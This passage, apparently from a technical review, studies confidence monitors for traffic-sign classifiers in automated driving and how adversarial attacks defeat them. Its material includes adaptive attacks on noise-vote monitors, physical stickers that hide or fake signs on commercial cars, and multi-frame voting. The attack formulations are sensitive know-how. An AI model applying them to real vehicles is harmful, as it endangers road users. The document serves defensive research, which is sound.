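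Sournac and colleagues prove that if an attack on EV-AT, the evidential version of adversarial training, changes the logarithm of every $\alpha_k$ by at most $\rho$, no class probability can change by more than a factor of $e^{2\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.1$, for example, a probability of 90% can't fall below about 74%. But training does not guarantee any particular value of $\rho$ for a new image.

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes several methods that connect uncertainty with certified robustness, including one that gives a probabilistic guarantee that the top class stays the same. These methods assume that perturbations follow a known distribution, but an attacker's perturbations may not follow it. A guarantee about the top class also does not cover its confidence score.

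Conformal prediction gives a set of classes instead of a single answer, chosen so that the set contains the true class at a fixed rate, such as 95%. Sournac and colleagues note that attacks can make these sets unreliable, and that researchers have developed robust versions in response. A robust set may have to be larger to maintain that rate. If it contains both "speed limit 30" and "speed limit 80", the car needs a fallback even if one of them is correct, so a test would have to report the size of the sets as well as how often they contain the right sign.

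## Confidence from noisy copies of the image

Woitschek and Schneider turned the idea of querying a classifier on noisy copies of an image into neighbourhood confidence, a confidence estimator for traffic sign classifiers. It needs only the class labels that the classifier outputs, so a carmaker can use it on a supplier's component without access to its internals.

### Counting votes

The method assumes that a trustworthy image lies well inside the region of its class, where small changes don't alter the answer. An image near the edge of the region is more doubtful, because a slight change can move it into another class. The algorithm has five steps:

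1. Classify the image $x$ and record the class $f(x)$.
2. Draw $N$ random noise patterns $n_1, \dots, n_N$, each the size of the image.
3. Multiply each pattern by a strength $\lambda$ and add it to the image, which gives $N$ copies $x + \lambda n_i$.
4. Classify the copies.
5. Report the share of copies that keep the original class:

$$\xi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x+\lambda n_i) = f(x)\big]$$

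If five of seven copies of a "speed limit 30" sign keep that label and two become "speed limit 80", the score is 71%.

Woitschek and Schneider got their best results with Rademacher noise, which moves each pixel value up or down by exactly $\lambda$ with equal probability. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a strength of $\lambda = 0.4$ is 102 steps on the 255-step scale, which is very heavy noise.

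The software can also count how many noisy copies are assigned to a class the car must not miss, rather than how many keep the original class. Woitschek and Schneider use pedestrians as their example. For signs, the class could be "stop", so a sign classified as "speed limit 30" would still raise an alarm if several of its noisy copies were classified as "stop".

With seven copies, the classifier processes eight images instead of one. Woitschek and Schneider argue that running them all through the network in one batch adds no relevant delay if the computer has enough capacity. This still takes eight times as much arithmetic, which could matter on an onboard computer that is already busy.

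### Eight possible scores

Woitschek and Schneider compared 2, 5, 7 and 10 copies and found that the number mainly affects how finely the score is graded. They chose seven, so the score can take only eight values: 0, 14, 29, 43, 57, 71, 86 and 100%. Thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99 have the same effect, because both require all seven copies to agree.

The score also varies by chance. If each copy keeps the class with probability $q$, the chance that all seven do, giving a perfect score, is $q^7$. This is 48% for an image whose class survives the noise 90% of the time, and 8% for one whose class survives 70% of the time. When both are scored once, the less stable image scores higher 9% of the time and ties 18% of the time. For the image at 90%, the standard deviation of the score is 11 percentage points with seven copies. Reducing it to 3 points would take 100 copies.

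Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, avoid the coarse scale by averaging probabilities instead of counting votes. They flip, shift or zoom the image, or change its contrast, and average the softmax probability that the classifier gives to the predicted class. If that probability is 95% for all seven copies of one image and 55% for all seven copies of another, every copy might keep its class, so the vote counts would be the same but the averages would differ. The method requires the supplier to provide probabilities. The changes imitate different viewing conditions, so they resemble what a car meets more closely than random noise does. Bahat and Shakhnarovich did not test the method on adversarial images.

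### Using gradients to choose the changes

Attribution-based confidence also counts how many altered copies keep their class, but it uses information from inside the network to choose the alterations. Jha, Raj and colleagues argue in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* that random sampling around an image becomes exponentially harder as the number of pixels grows. Most pixels have little influence on the network's answer, so changing them reveals little.

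Their method first computes an attribution $A_j$ for each pixel value $x_j$, which estimates how much that value contributed to the logit of the predicted class. It then selects values to change with probability

$$P_j = \frac{|A_j/x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k/x_k|}$$

and replaces them with a baseline, usually black. If three pixel values have ratios of 6, 3 and 1, the method picks them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The standard way to compute attributions, integrated gradients, follows a path from an all-black image to the real one and averages the gradient along the way. The ratio $A_j/x_j$ is then just that average gradient.

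In one example, a printed patch caused the network to classify an image of a sailing boat as a "banana". When the pixels with the highest attribution were masked, the network classified many copies as the right kind of boat again. An ordinary photograph of the boat kept its class under the same masking. On a network trained on handwritten digits, 70% of digits had confidence scores above 0.85, compared with 19% of pictures of clothing and 26% of pictures of letters.

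In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (2019), one reviewer pointed out that an attacker who knew about the attributions could obtain high confidence for adversarial images. The same reviewer doubted that attributions on ImageNet photographs are concentrated enough for the sampling to help much. A second reviewer objected to the black baseline because the method can then never assign importance to a black pixel. This is a drawback for speed limit signs, since the method can darken the white area around a black digit but not the digit itself. The second reviewer also asked for an AUROC, because plots of the score's distribution make it hard to compare methods.

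Jha and colleagues acknowledge that small perturbations can change attributions, but say that attacking the classifier and its confidence together is harder than attacking the classifier alone. The method needs gradients, so a carmaker that gets only class labels from its classifier can't use it.

### Results on shifted, foreign and attacked signs

Woitschek and Schneider compared the two methods on a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, trained on GTSRB without added variation in the training images. This classifier's accuracy fell from 99.3% on ordinary test images to 92.9% on altered ones. They tested neighbourhood confidence at strengths of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and used seven copies of each image for every method.

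On the altered signs, accuracy among accepted answers rose with the threshold for both methods. It rose more under neighbourhood confidence, and jumped clearly as soon as the monitor rejected images that scored zero. A strength of 0.4 gave the best result.

In a preliminary test with ten noisy copies at a strength of 0.2, accepting only scores of at least 0.4 raised accuracy from 92.9% to about 95%. This gain is hard to judge because the paper does not report coverage, the share of images the monitor accepts. The monitor would have had to reject only 2% of the images if every rejected answer was wrong, but 42% if only one in ten was.

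Mean confidence gives one clue about coverage. On the altered signs it was about 0.6 or lower, even without an attack. With a mean of 0.6, at most 60% of the images can have a perfect score, so a monitor that required all seven votes would reject at least 40%. Since the classifier misread only 7% of the images, the monitor would reject correct readings for at least 33% of all images. A lower threshold would keep more of them, but the paper doesn't show how many.

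On the Chinese signs, where no answer can be right, neighbourhood confidence with a noise strength of 0.4 did about as well as attribution-based confidence, and a strength of 0.5 did slightly better. This comparison favours heavy noise because it lowers the score of almost any image, and an estimator that gave every image zero would do best. With two copies at a strength of 0.2, about 40% of the Chinese signs got a perfect score, while with five or seven copies about 40% got zero.

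The attack was PGD on the altered signs, with budgets up to $\varepsilon = 0.25$. That is 64 steps out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or eight times the budget in many of the tests on general photographs. Mean confidence fell for every method as soon as the attack began. With noise of strength 0.3, it then rose considerably as the attack grew stronger, as the softmax score does once an attack continues past the class boundary. A stronger attack pushes the image deeper into the region of the wrong class, until noise of strength 0.3 can no longer push many copies out. Noise of strength 0.4 or 0.5 moves the copies further, and confidence did not rise again at those strengths within the tested budgets.

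Stronger noise also lowers confidence in unattacked signs, which leaves a smaller difference for a monitor to detect. Woitschek and Schneider chose a strength of 0.4 as the best compromise between a reasonable starting confidence and a lasting drop under attack. They chose it using the same experiments they used to compare the methods, so a different set of signs might favour another strength.

Woitschek and Schneider compared random noise only with attribution-based confidence, which they limited to seven copies and a single backward pass to keep the extra computation small. Integrated gradients require many passes, but Jha and colleagues had found that they separated unfamiliar images better than plain gradients did. The result therefore shows that random noise can match a reduced version of attribution-based confidence, but gives little evidence about the full version. A comparison with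 the plain softmax score would have been more useful to a carmaker deciding whether to insist on receiving scores. The study also doesn't test an adaptive attack or measure running time, although its argument depends on real-time use.

Woitschek and Schneider suggest raising the low scores on sound readings by calibrating the score to current driving conditions or by training the classifier with stronger image variation. In preliminary experiments, such training enlarged the class regions and raised average confidence on unattacked signs, but it would need the supplier's help.

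### Why random noise can miss a nearby boundary

A linear classifier shows how much weaker random noise is than an attack. With two classes, such a classifier computes a gap $g = w \cdot x + b$ from the pixel values $x$ and weights $w$, and its answer depends on the sign of $g$. As with FGSM, the changes that an attack makes to the pixel values all add up. Random noise moves each value by $\lambda$ in a random direction, so most contributions cancel:

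$$\text{shift from attack} = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|, \qquad \text{typical shift from noise} = \lambda \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The sum of absolute weights can be up to $\sqrt{n}$ times the root of the sum of squares, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the ratio can reach 55 if all weights have the same size. The ratio is about 44 if the weights follow a bell curve, and 1 if only one pixel value matters.

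Suppose all 3,072 weights are +1 or −1, pixel values range from 0 to 1, and a stop sign has a gap of 90. The table shows what happens to it under attack and how often a noisy copy keeps the attacked image's class. The calculations don't account for the limits at black and white.

| Attack budget (of 255) | Gap | Answer | Copies that keep the class, λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
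| 0 | 90 | Stop | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 42 | Stop | 99% | 97% | 93% |
| 6 | 18 | Stop | 86% | 79% | 74% |
| 8 | −6 | Wrong | 65% | 61% | 59% |
| 10 | −30 | Wrong | 97% | 92% | 86% |
| 12 | −55 | Wrong | 99.9% | 99% | 98% |

Before the attack, almost every noisy copy keeps its class, even with noise of strength 0.4, which changes each pixel value by 102 steps. Yet an attack can change the class by changing each value by only 8 steps. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a sign would be hard to attack.

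This alone is not a failure of the estimator, because the unattacked sign really is a stop sign and the car should accept it. The estimator should reject the attacked version. At a strength of 0.4, it can do that for a budget of 8, where all seven copies agree only 3% of the time. At a budget of 12, they agree 95% of the time, and the monitor accepts the wrong answer.

Stronger noise delays this recovery, as it did in Woitschek and Schneider's test, but the real network was much more sensitive to noise than the example. At a noise strength of 0.4, the network's mean confidence was still low at a budget of 64 steps. A real network has unequal weights, curved class boundaries and, with 43 classes, many more boundaries for a noisy copy to cross.

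### Measurements on traffic sign networks

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a similar result for any image near a flat boundary. Let $d$ be the straight-line distance from the image to the boundary, measured in the space of all pixel values. If noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius $r$ around the image, with $r$ at least as large as $d$, then

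$$P(\text{noise changes the class}) \le \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{d^2}{r^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

For a colour image of 30 by 30 pixels, $n$ is 2,700. Even if the radius is ten times the distance to the boundary, at most one noisy copy in about 1.6 million crosses it.

They also measured the effect on GTSRB. They trained five small networks, each to tell apart two signs that look clearly different. Accuracy on test images ranged from 97.6% to 100%. For each correctly classified image, they searched along the gradient direction for the smallest change that flipped the answer. Such a change existed for 33% to 95% of the images, depending on the pair of signs. They then applied 2,000 random perturbations to each of these vulnerable images and checked whether any changed the class.

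| Largest noise, relative to the smallest attack found | Vulnerable images flipped by at least one of 2,000 draws: median of the five networks | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Same length | 0% | 0–1.8% |
| 2 times | 0.4% | 0–2.8% |
| 5 times | 5% | 3–33% |
| 10 times | 36% | 11–82% |

An image counts as flipped here if even one of 2,000 draws flips it. Seven draws would include a flip that rare about 0.35% of the time.

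The networks were nevertheless far more sensitive to noise than the theorem suggests. For noise ten times as long as the attack, the formula gives at most a 0.13% chance that any of 2,000 draws crosses the boundary, but the median network's prediction flipped at least once on 36% of vulnerable images. One likely reason is that a single gradient direction doesn't lead to the nearest boundary. If that boundary were only half the attack's length away, at least one crossing in 2,000 draws would be almost certain. Curved boundaries probably contribute too.

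Neighbourhood confidence also uses much more noise than most of these tests. At a strength of 0.4, a noisy copy of a 30 by 30 image is 20.8 away from the original, if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The smallest attacks on the sign networks had average lengths between 0.24 and 1.95, so the noise is roughly 11 to 87 times as long. The low figures in the upper rows of the table therefore help explain why Woitschek and Schneider's method needs noise so heavy that many correct readings also lose votes, and they are not evidence against the method.

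Sutton and colleagues repeated the test on two ImageNet networks with 150,528 pixel values per image. Attacks flipped more than 94% of the correctly classified images, but noise ten times as long flipped only 2.5% of the vulnerable images on one network and 1.4% on the other. Noise that is strong enough for small sign cutouts could therefore be far too weak for a classifier that takes larger ones. A carmaker would have to choose the noise strength separately for each supplier's component, which weakens the case for a single score that works the same way everywhere.

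Sutton and colleagues conclude that random noise is an inefficient way to detect adversarial weaknesses, because the number of noisy copies needed grows exponentially with the number of pixel values. This applies most directly to searching for weaknesses around a clean image. An attacked image that has only just crossed a boundary is easier to detect, as the linear example shows.

### Noise errors as a sign of nearby attacks

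Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, interpret much the same geometry differently. In their view, mistakes on noisy images and adversarial mistakes come from the same boundaries, so the rate of one predicts the distance to the other. For a linear classifier the relation is exact. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each pixel value causes an error rate of $\mu$, the nearest error is at a distance of

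$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a 32 by 32 colour image lies 5.54 away, about 24 times as far. A few errors in heavy noise therefore imply that a tiny adversarial change exists.

Ford and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and used PGD to search for the nearest adversarial error. For most images, the relationship between this noise level and the distance to the error was close to that predicted for a linear classifier. Training on noisy images and adversarial training both increased the tolerable noise and the distance to the nearest error. Several defences that other researchers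 had already broken did not improve robustness to noise either, so a simple noise test could have revealed their weakness early.

The link has exceptions. One adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small attacks better but did no better in noise. Sutton and colleagues also found that training with random noise hardly reduced the share of CIFAR-10 images vulnerable to attack, although attacks had to be somewhat larger on average. Part of the disagreement probably arises because they counted the images that an attack of up to a fixed, fairly large size could flip, while Ford and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest error.

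Both studies are compatible with the view that noise carries information about nearby boundaries, but that it takes many copies to extract it. If noise changes the class 1% of the time, seven copies reveal at least one change in only 7% of trials. A 95% chance of seeing one takes 299 copies. Applying the formula to neighbourhood confidence at a strength of 0.4, again with equal weights and 3,072 pixel values, gives these figures:

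| Noisy copies that keep the class | Chance of a perfect score with 7 copies | Attack budget that flips the answer (of 255) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 48% | 2.4 |
| 99% | 93% | 4.3 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 5.7 |

Equal weights are the worst case, so a real sign classifier should usually need a larger attack than this. But the table shows that a perfect score is possible even when the boundary is well within the common budget of 8.

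A carmaker might ask its supplier to train the classifier on noisy images, so that correct labels keep more of the votes from the noisy copies. However, Ford and colleagues found that training on noise and adversarial training both made networks less accurate in severe fog and at low contrast. On the strongest contrast change, an adversarially trained network was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for the ordinary one.

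Testers also need to add noise the same way the car will. An ImageNet network trained with noise was 57% accurate on very noisy images when the noise was added in memory, but only 10% accurate when the noisy images were loaded from compressed files. The two versions looked almost the same to a person. A threshold chosen using saved JPEG copies could be badly wrong for a camera pipeline that adds the noise in memory.

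### An attack on the votes

PGD in Woitschek and Schneider's test tried only to change the class, and did nothing to keep the noisy copies in agreement. An attacker who knows about the votes can optimise the perturbation $\delta$ over many noisy copies at once. If $t$ is the wrong class, $p_t$ its softmax probability and $M$ the number of copies, the attack solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log p_t(x+\delta+\lambda n_i) \quad \text{with every pixel change within } \varepsilon$$

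The vote count has no useful gradient, but the probabilities do. An attacker without access to the probabilities could compute the perturbation on a substitute network. Carlini and Wagner attacked dropout in much the same way.

*Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) describes an attack on a detector that relied on the logits of attacked images changing more under noise than those of ordinary images. The attack produced adversarial images with logits like those of ordinary images, which made them nearly as stable under noise as clean images. A new detector was trained to recognise these images, but a further adaptive attack cut its detection rate to 1.7% at a false alarm rate of 5%. The result doesn't transfer directly to neighbourhood confidence, which uses only labels rather than logits, but it does make the drop in confidence under ordinary PGD weak evidence of security.

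Drawing fresh noise for every image makes the attack harder because the perturbation has to work with noise patterns the attacker has never seen. Fixed patterns would give an image the same score every time, which helps with testing and debugging, but an attacker who learned them could fit the perturbation to just those seven noisy copies.

An attacker who wants the car to ignore a sign has an easier task, because the attack doesn't have to change the classification. In the linear example, an attack with a budget of 6 leaves the stop sign correctly classified, but at a noise strength of 0.4 all seven copies agree only 19% of the time. A monitor that required seven matching votes would reject the correct reading in about four cases out of five.

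## Altered road signs and decisions over many frames

An attacker with no access to a car's software can still put a sticker on a road sign. The camera records the sticker from a changing distance and in whatever light there is, and the classifier processes many frames of the sign before the car passes it.

### Why a pixel budget does not describe a sticker

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the constraints on altering a physical sign to fool a classifier. Distance, viewing angle and light change as the car approaches, and a printer can't reproduce every colour exactly. The attacker can alter the sign but not the background, whereas FGSM and PGD alter the whole image. The change also has to be large enough for a camera to register, which rules out many of the tiny perturbations that work on image files.

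The perturbation budget ε is a poor measure of how much a sticker alters an image, because it limits only the largest change to any pixel value. A black sticker covering 2% of a white sign changes the pixel values under it by up to 255 steps and leaves the rest unchanged. The average change across the sign is about 5 steps, less than in an attack that changes every value by 8, but the largest change is about 32 times as big. A classifier that withstands every attack at ε = 8 may therefore still misread the sign with the sticker. A budget of 255 would allow the sticker, but it would also let the attacker replace the entire image.

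Researchers usually describe a sticker with a mask $m$, which is 1 where the sticker covers the image $x$ and 0 elsewhere. If $\delta$ is the sticker's pattern, the altered image is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = m \odot \delta + (1-m) \odot x$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The limit then applies to the covered area, not to the size of the change.

Neither measure shows how noticeable the alteration is. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, found that standard measures of total pixel change poorly reflect what people notice, so they also judged their signs by eye. A small red dot on a white sign stands out, but can count as a smaller change than a faint grey one.

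The strength of a physical alteration can also vary with the lighting. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) tested signs treated with fluorescent ink under an ultraviolet lamp. The treatment hid the sign from one detector in 92% of frames at 200 lux, a dim indoor level, but in only 31% at 3,000 lux. Attacks that made a ResNet-50 classifier misread the sign were less sensitive to light, and their success rate fell from 100% to 84%.

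### Early tests in the lab and on the road

Researchers at first disagreed about whether printed attacks would work. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), researchers attached printed, perturbed stop signs to a real one and drove towards it. The detector rarely misread them.

Eykholt and colleagues instead computed alterations meant to work across many distances and angles. They attacked two classifiers whose weights they had. LISA-CNN recognised 17 types of American sign with 91% accuracy, and GTSRB-CNN reached 95.7% on the German benchmark after they replaced its stop signs with American ones. They photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60° to the side. They also published the top score for every position, so readers can count how many wrong readings a threshold would accept.

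| Altered sign | Network | Wrong readings, of 15 | Wrong and above 0.6 | Wrong and above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, full poster | LISA-CNN | 15 | 14 | 2 |
| Stop sign, graffiti-like stickers | LISA-CNN | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Right-turn sign, poster | LISA-CNN | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 13 | 12 | 8 |

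A softmax threshold of 0.9 would have rejected nearly every error on LISA-CNN, but the tables list no scores for unaltered signs, so they don't show how many correct readings it would also have rejected. On GTSRB-CNN, the same threshold would have accepted 8 of the 13 wrong readings. The two correct readings scored 0.75 and 0.90, lower than all eight of those wrong readings.

Eykholt and colleagues also drove towards the stop signs at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth video frame. The poster produced the attacker's chosen class in every frame on LISA-CNN, and the abstract stickers did so in 84.8% of frames on LISA-CNN and 87.5% on GTSRB-CNN. They cropped the images by hand, which helped the attack. With random crops, the abstract stickers produced the chosen class only 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, although the classifiers still misclassified the sign 90% and 100%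 of the time, respectively.

Two other studies of physical attacks recorded confidence. *DARTS* (2018) reports drive-by tests in which the classifier processed one frame in five. Its confidence was high in the frames where it predicted the attacker's target class. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) plots the scores frame by frame. In several frames, the correct class's score dropped sharply while the scores of wrong classes rose. Neither result suggests that a low softmax score reliably indicates a sticker.

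Morgulis and colleagues tested the attack on a production car on a test track in Israel. They had no access to the car's recognition software, so they used their own classifier to compute altered speed limit signs. They tested about 1,500 of these on a different classifier by displaying them on a television screen, then printed a selection of those that fooled it from most angles. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and each did so on almost every lap, at speeds from 30 to 70 km/h.

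The 40% applies only to signs that had passed this screening. It includes signs that froze the recognition system for about a minute, which Morgulis and colleagues counted as successes. They counted an attack as a failure if the car ignored the sign, although a driver who relies on the display would then miss a speed limit.

### Commercial systems that remember signs

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues made the first large measurement of such attacks on commercial systems. They tested four recent car models from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States, using stickers meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from the car. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave five pairs of car and sign. They tested each pair with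 three published attack methods, each computed on two research networks, for a total of 30 combinations.

Wang and colleagues ran each combination three times. The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and succeeded every time in two, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The papers that introduced the three methods had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when moving an attack from one research network to another. Those reported rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The method with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one of the two successes came from a method with a reported rate of 18.9%.

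The test conditions limit how far these results apply to ordinary traffic. The cars drove at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure in bright sun, so they had far more time to detect each sign than they would on a road. Three failed attacks in a row are also too few to rule out an attack that works fairly often.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the low success rate to the cars' memory of detected signs. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign. Object tracking typically keeps a detection for at most three seconds, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed during the whole approach, while one that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once.

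Their system-level measures express this difference. They divide the approach distance $d$ into $n$ equal stretches, and $f_i$ is the share of frames in stretch $i$ in which the attack succeeds. If the car drives at speed $v$ and has to see a sign for a time $t$ to store it, it has $d/(vt)$ chances to do so. The success rates for hiding a sign and for creating a false one are

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (f_i)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-f_i)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

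If an attack works in half the frames of every stretch and the car has five chances to read the sign, the hiding attack succeeds 3.1% of the time and the false-sign attack succeeds 96.9% of the time.

The next table gives the hiding measure for stop signs that Wang and colleagues printed and filmed outdoors. RP2 is Eykholt and colleagues' method, FTE comes from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, and SIB is a method from 2019. The white-box columns show results for the network used to compute the attack, and the other columns show averages over six different networks.

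| Method | White-box: frames | White-box: system | Other networks: frames | Other networks: system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 fooled its own network in more frames than the other networks, but its system-level rate was lower there. Between 5 and 10 metres, it worked in only 10% of frames on its own network, and one such gap is enough for the car to store the sign. SIB also has a version that creates a false stop sign, which worked on SIB's own network in only about a third as many frames as the hiding version but had a system-level rate of 87.6%.

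These system-level figures depend heavily on $t$. The experiments showed only that one second is enough, so Wang and colleagues averaged over values of $t$ from 0.05 to 1 second. For white-box RP2 at 30 mph, the formula gives 15% if the car needs a full second and 2% if it needs half a second.

The formulas also multiply success rates as if the stretches were independent. But a sticker that works against a particular network in one stretch may well work in all of them. If the attack always either succeeded in all five stretches or failed in all five, the 3.1% and 96.9% in the earlier example would both become 50%. The commercial tests suggest such dependence, since each combination gave the same result in all three of its runs.

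Memory can't fully explain why attacks failed. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop sign recognition, and both successful attacks were on a car with memory.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the prediction that false signs are easier to trigger. Ma and colleagues used an image generator to design pictures that a camera system reads as a sign but most people don't. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought such a picture contained a real sign. On two commercial systems, the pictures triggered a false 5 km/h limit or "children crossing" sign in 97% of runs, with ten runs per scenario. Ma and colleagues cleared the cars' memory between runs. Their method, signs and test conditions differ from those of Wang and colleagues, so the gap between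 97% and 6.67% can't all be due to memory.

It therefore makes sense for a carmaker to put a monitor where the car decides whether to store a sign. The system needs to read a sign correctly only once to defend against a hiding attack, but the monitor has to reject a false sign every time the car could store it.

### Patches around the edge of a sign

In *The Outline of Deception* (December 2025), Ji, Hu and colleagues tested patches that follow the rim of a sign and leave the digits or symbol uncovered. The patches cover less than 10% of the image on average, and they change it less than PGD does, with an average pixel difference of 6.3 steps compared with 10.4 for PGD.

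For the physical test, Ji and colleagues printed altered Chinese signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, at angles of up to 15°. All four classifiers read the unaltered prints correctly.

| Classifier | Altered prints misread | Mean confidence when the attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB-CNN (used to compute the patches) | 78.3% | 0.66 |
| MobileNet | 43.3% | 0.74 |
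| ResNet-18 | 46.7% | 0.78 |
| ResNet-50 | 51.7% | 0.73 |

The confidence column is 1 minus the drop that Ji and colleagues report. Even patches that failed to change the class lowered confidence, as an underconfidence attack does. Mean confidence in these cases was 0.66, so at most 73% of the readings can have scored 0.9 or more, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.9 would have rejected at least 27% of them. Ji and colleagues don't report confidence for the successful attacks, which a carmaker would need to judge whether the monitor would catch them.

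The test distances are also very short. A sign that fills the width of an A4 sheet at 1.5 metres looks about as large as a 60-centimetre road sign at 4.3 metres, by which point a car has almost passed the sign. Success fell as the distance grew, and the study included no moving vehicle.

### Ten frames of one sign

Suppose a monitor accepts altered signs in 10% of frames. If ten frames of a sign were independent checks, it would accept all ten for only one altered sign in ten billion. But the same 10% rate could also mean that one altered sign in ten fools the monitor from every distance, in which case it would accept all ten frames for one altered sign in ten.

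If any two frames have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ frames is only as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten frames are worth 5.3 independent frames at a correlation of 0.1, but only 1.8 at 0.5 and 1.1 at 0.9.

Classification errors are strongly dependent across frames even without an attacker. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, used GTSRB image series showing one physical sign as the car approaches. They added rain, haze, darkness, dirt and other effects, and kept most of them constant throughout each series. Their classifier misread 7.89% of single frames. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over ten frames would be wrong for less than 0.06% of signs. The measured rate after ten frames was 3.69%,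 more than 60 times as high. Voting still helped, but less than it would with independent errors, because dirt that hides a digit in one frame usually hides it in the next.

A sticker has the same persistence, and the attacker has designed it to work from many positions. The head-on photographs in Eykholt and colleagues' GTSRB-CNN test approximate a straight approach to the altered stop sign:

| Distance | 40 ft | 30 ft | 25 ft | 20 ft | 15 ft | 10 ft | 5 ft |
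|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Limit 80 | Limit 80 | Limit 80 | Limit 80 | Limit 80 | Limit 80 | Limit 80 |
| Score | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

With these readings, the Edge-TSR dashboard system described earlier would lock "speed limit 80" after the third one. No other label could then beat the mean score of "speed limit 80" by the required 0.05, because no score can exceed 1. The rule, which is meant to stop the display from flickering, would keep the wrong label there permanently.

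Classifications were less consistent for photographs taken from the side. GTSRB-CNN classified the sign correctly at 15° from both 10 and 15 feet, but as "keep right" at 45° from 5 feet. Frames from different angles can therefore reveal a sticker that frames from a straight approach don't, though a car on a straight road captures few angled frames until it is very close to the sign.

### Combining confidence across frames

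Groß and colleagues compared several ways to attach an uncertainty to a majority vote over frames. Multiplying the uncertainties of all the frames assumes independence. Taking the lowest is reliable only if no frame's uncertainty is underestimated, and taking the highest is the cautious choice. Their method, a timeseries-aware uncertainty wrapper, uses labelled series to estimate how often the vote is wrong in different circumstances.

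The second column of the next table shows the results of applying the simple rules to the seven altered stop sign readings, with 1 minus the softmax score as each frame's uncertainty. The other columns show Groß and colleagues' results on unattacked signs. Overconfidence is the part of the Brier score that comes from underestimating the error rate, and lower is better in both columns.

| Rule | Uncertainty for the altered stop sign | Brier score | Overconfidence |
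|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 0.0000000002% | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Lowest | 1% | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Highest | 12% | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Wrapper | not tested | 0.0356 | 0 |

Multiplication would put the chance of error at about two in a trillion for a stop sign that the classifier had misread every time. Even the cautious rule would put it at only 12%. Multiplication has a better Brier score than the cautious rule despite being far more overconfident, so the Brier score alone would also mislead a carmaker here.

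The wrapper is a decision tree that uses image conditions, such as rain or a dirty lens, and four facts about the series of readings: the share that agree with the vote, the number so far, the number of different classes, and the summed certainty of those that agree. Of these four, the share and the summed certainty were enough to reach the best Brier score. For 65.9% of cases, the wrapper bounded the chance of error at 0.72%, with 99.9% statistical confidence. It needs only class labels from the classifier, so a carmaker could add it to a supplier's component if the car can measure the image conditions.

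Groß and colleagues didn't test attacks. The wrapper would probably do badly against one that causes the same misreading in every frame, because it has learned to assign low uncertainty to seven matching readings in clear weather. The 0.72% applies only to signs and conditions like those used for calibration, which included no stickers.

### Lane centring near a road patch

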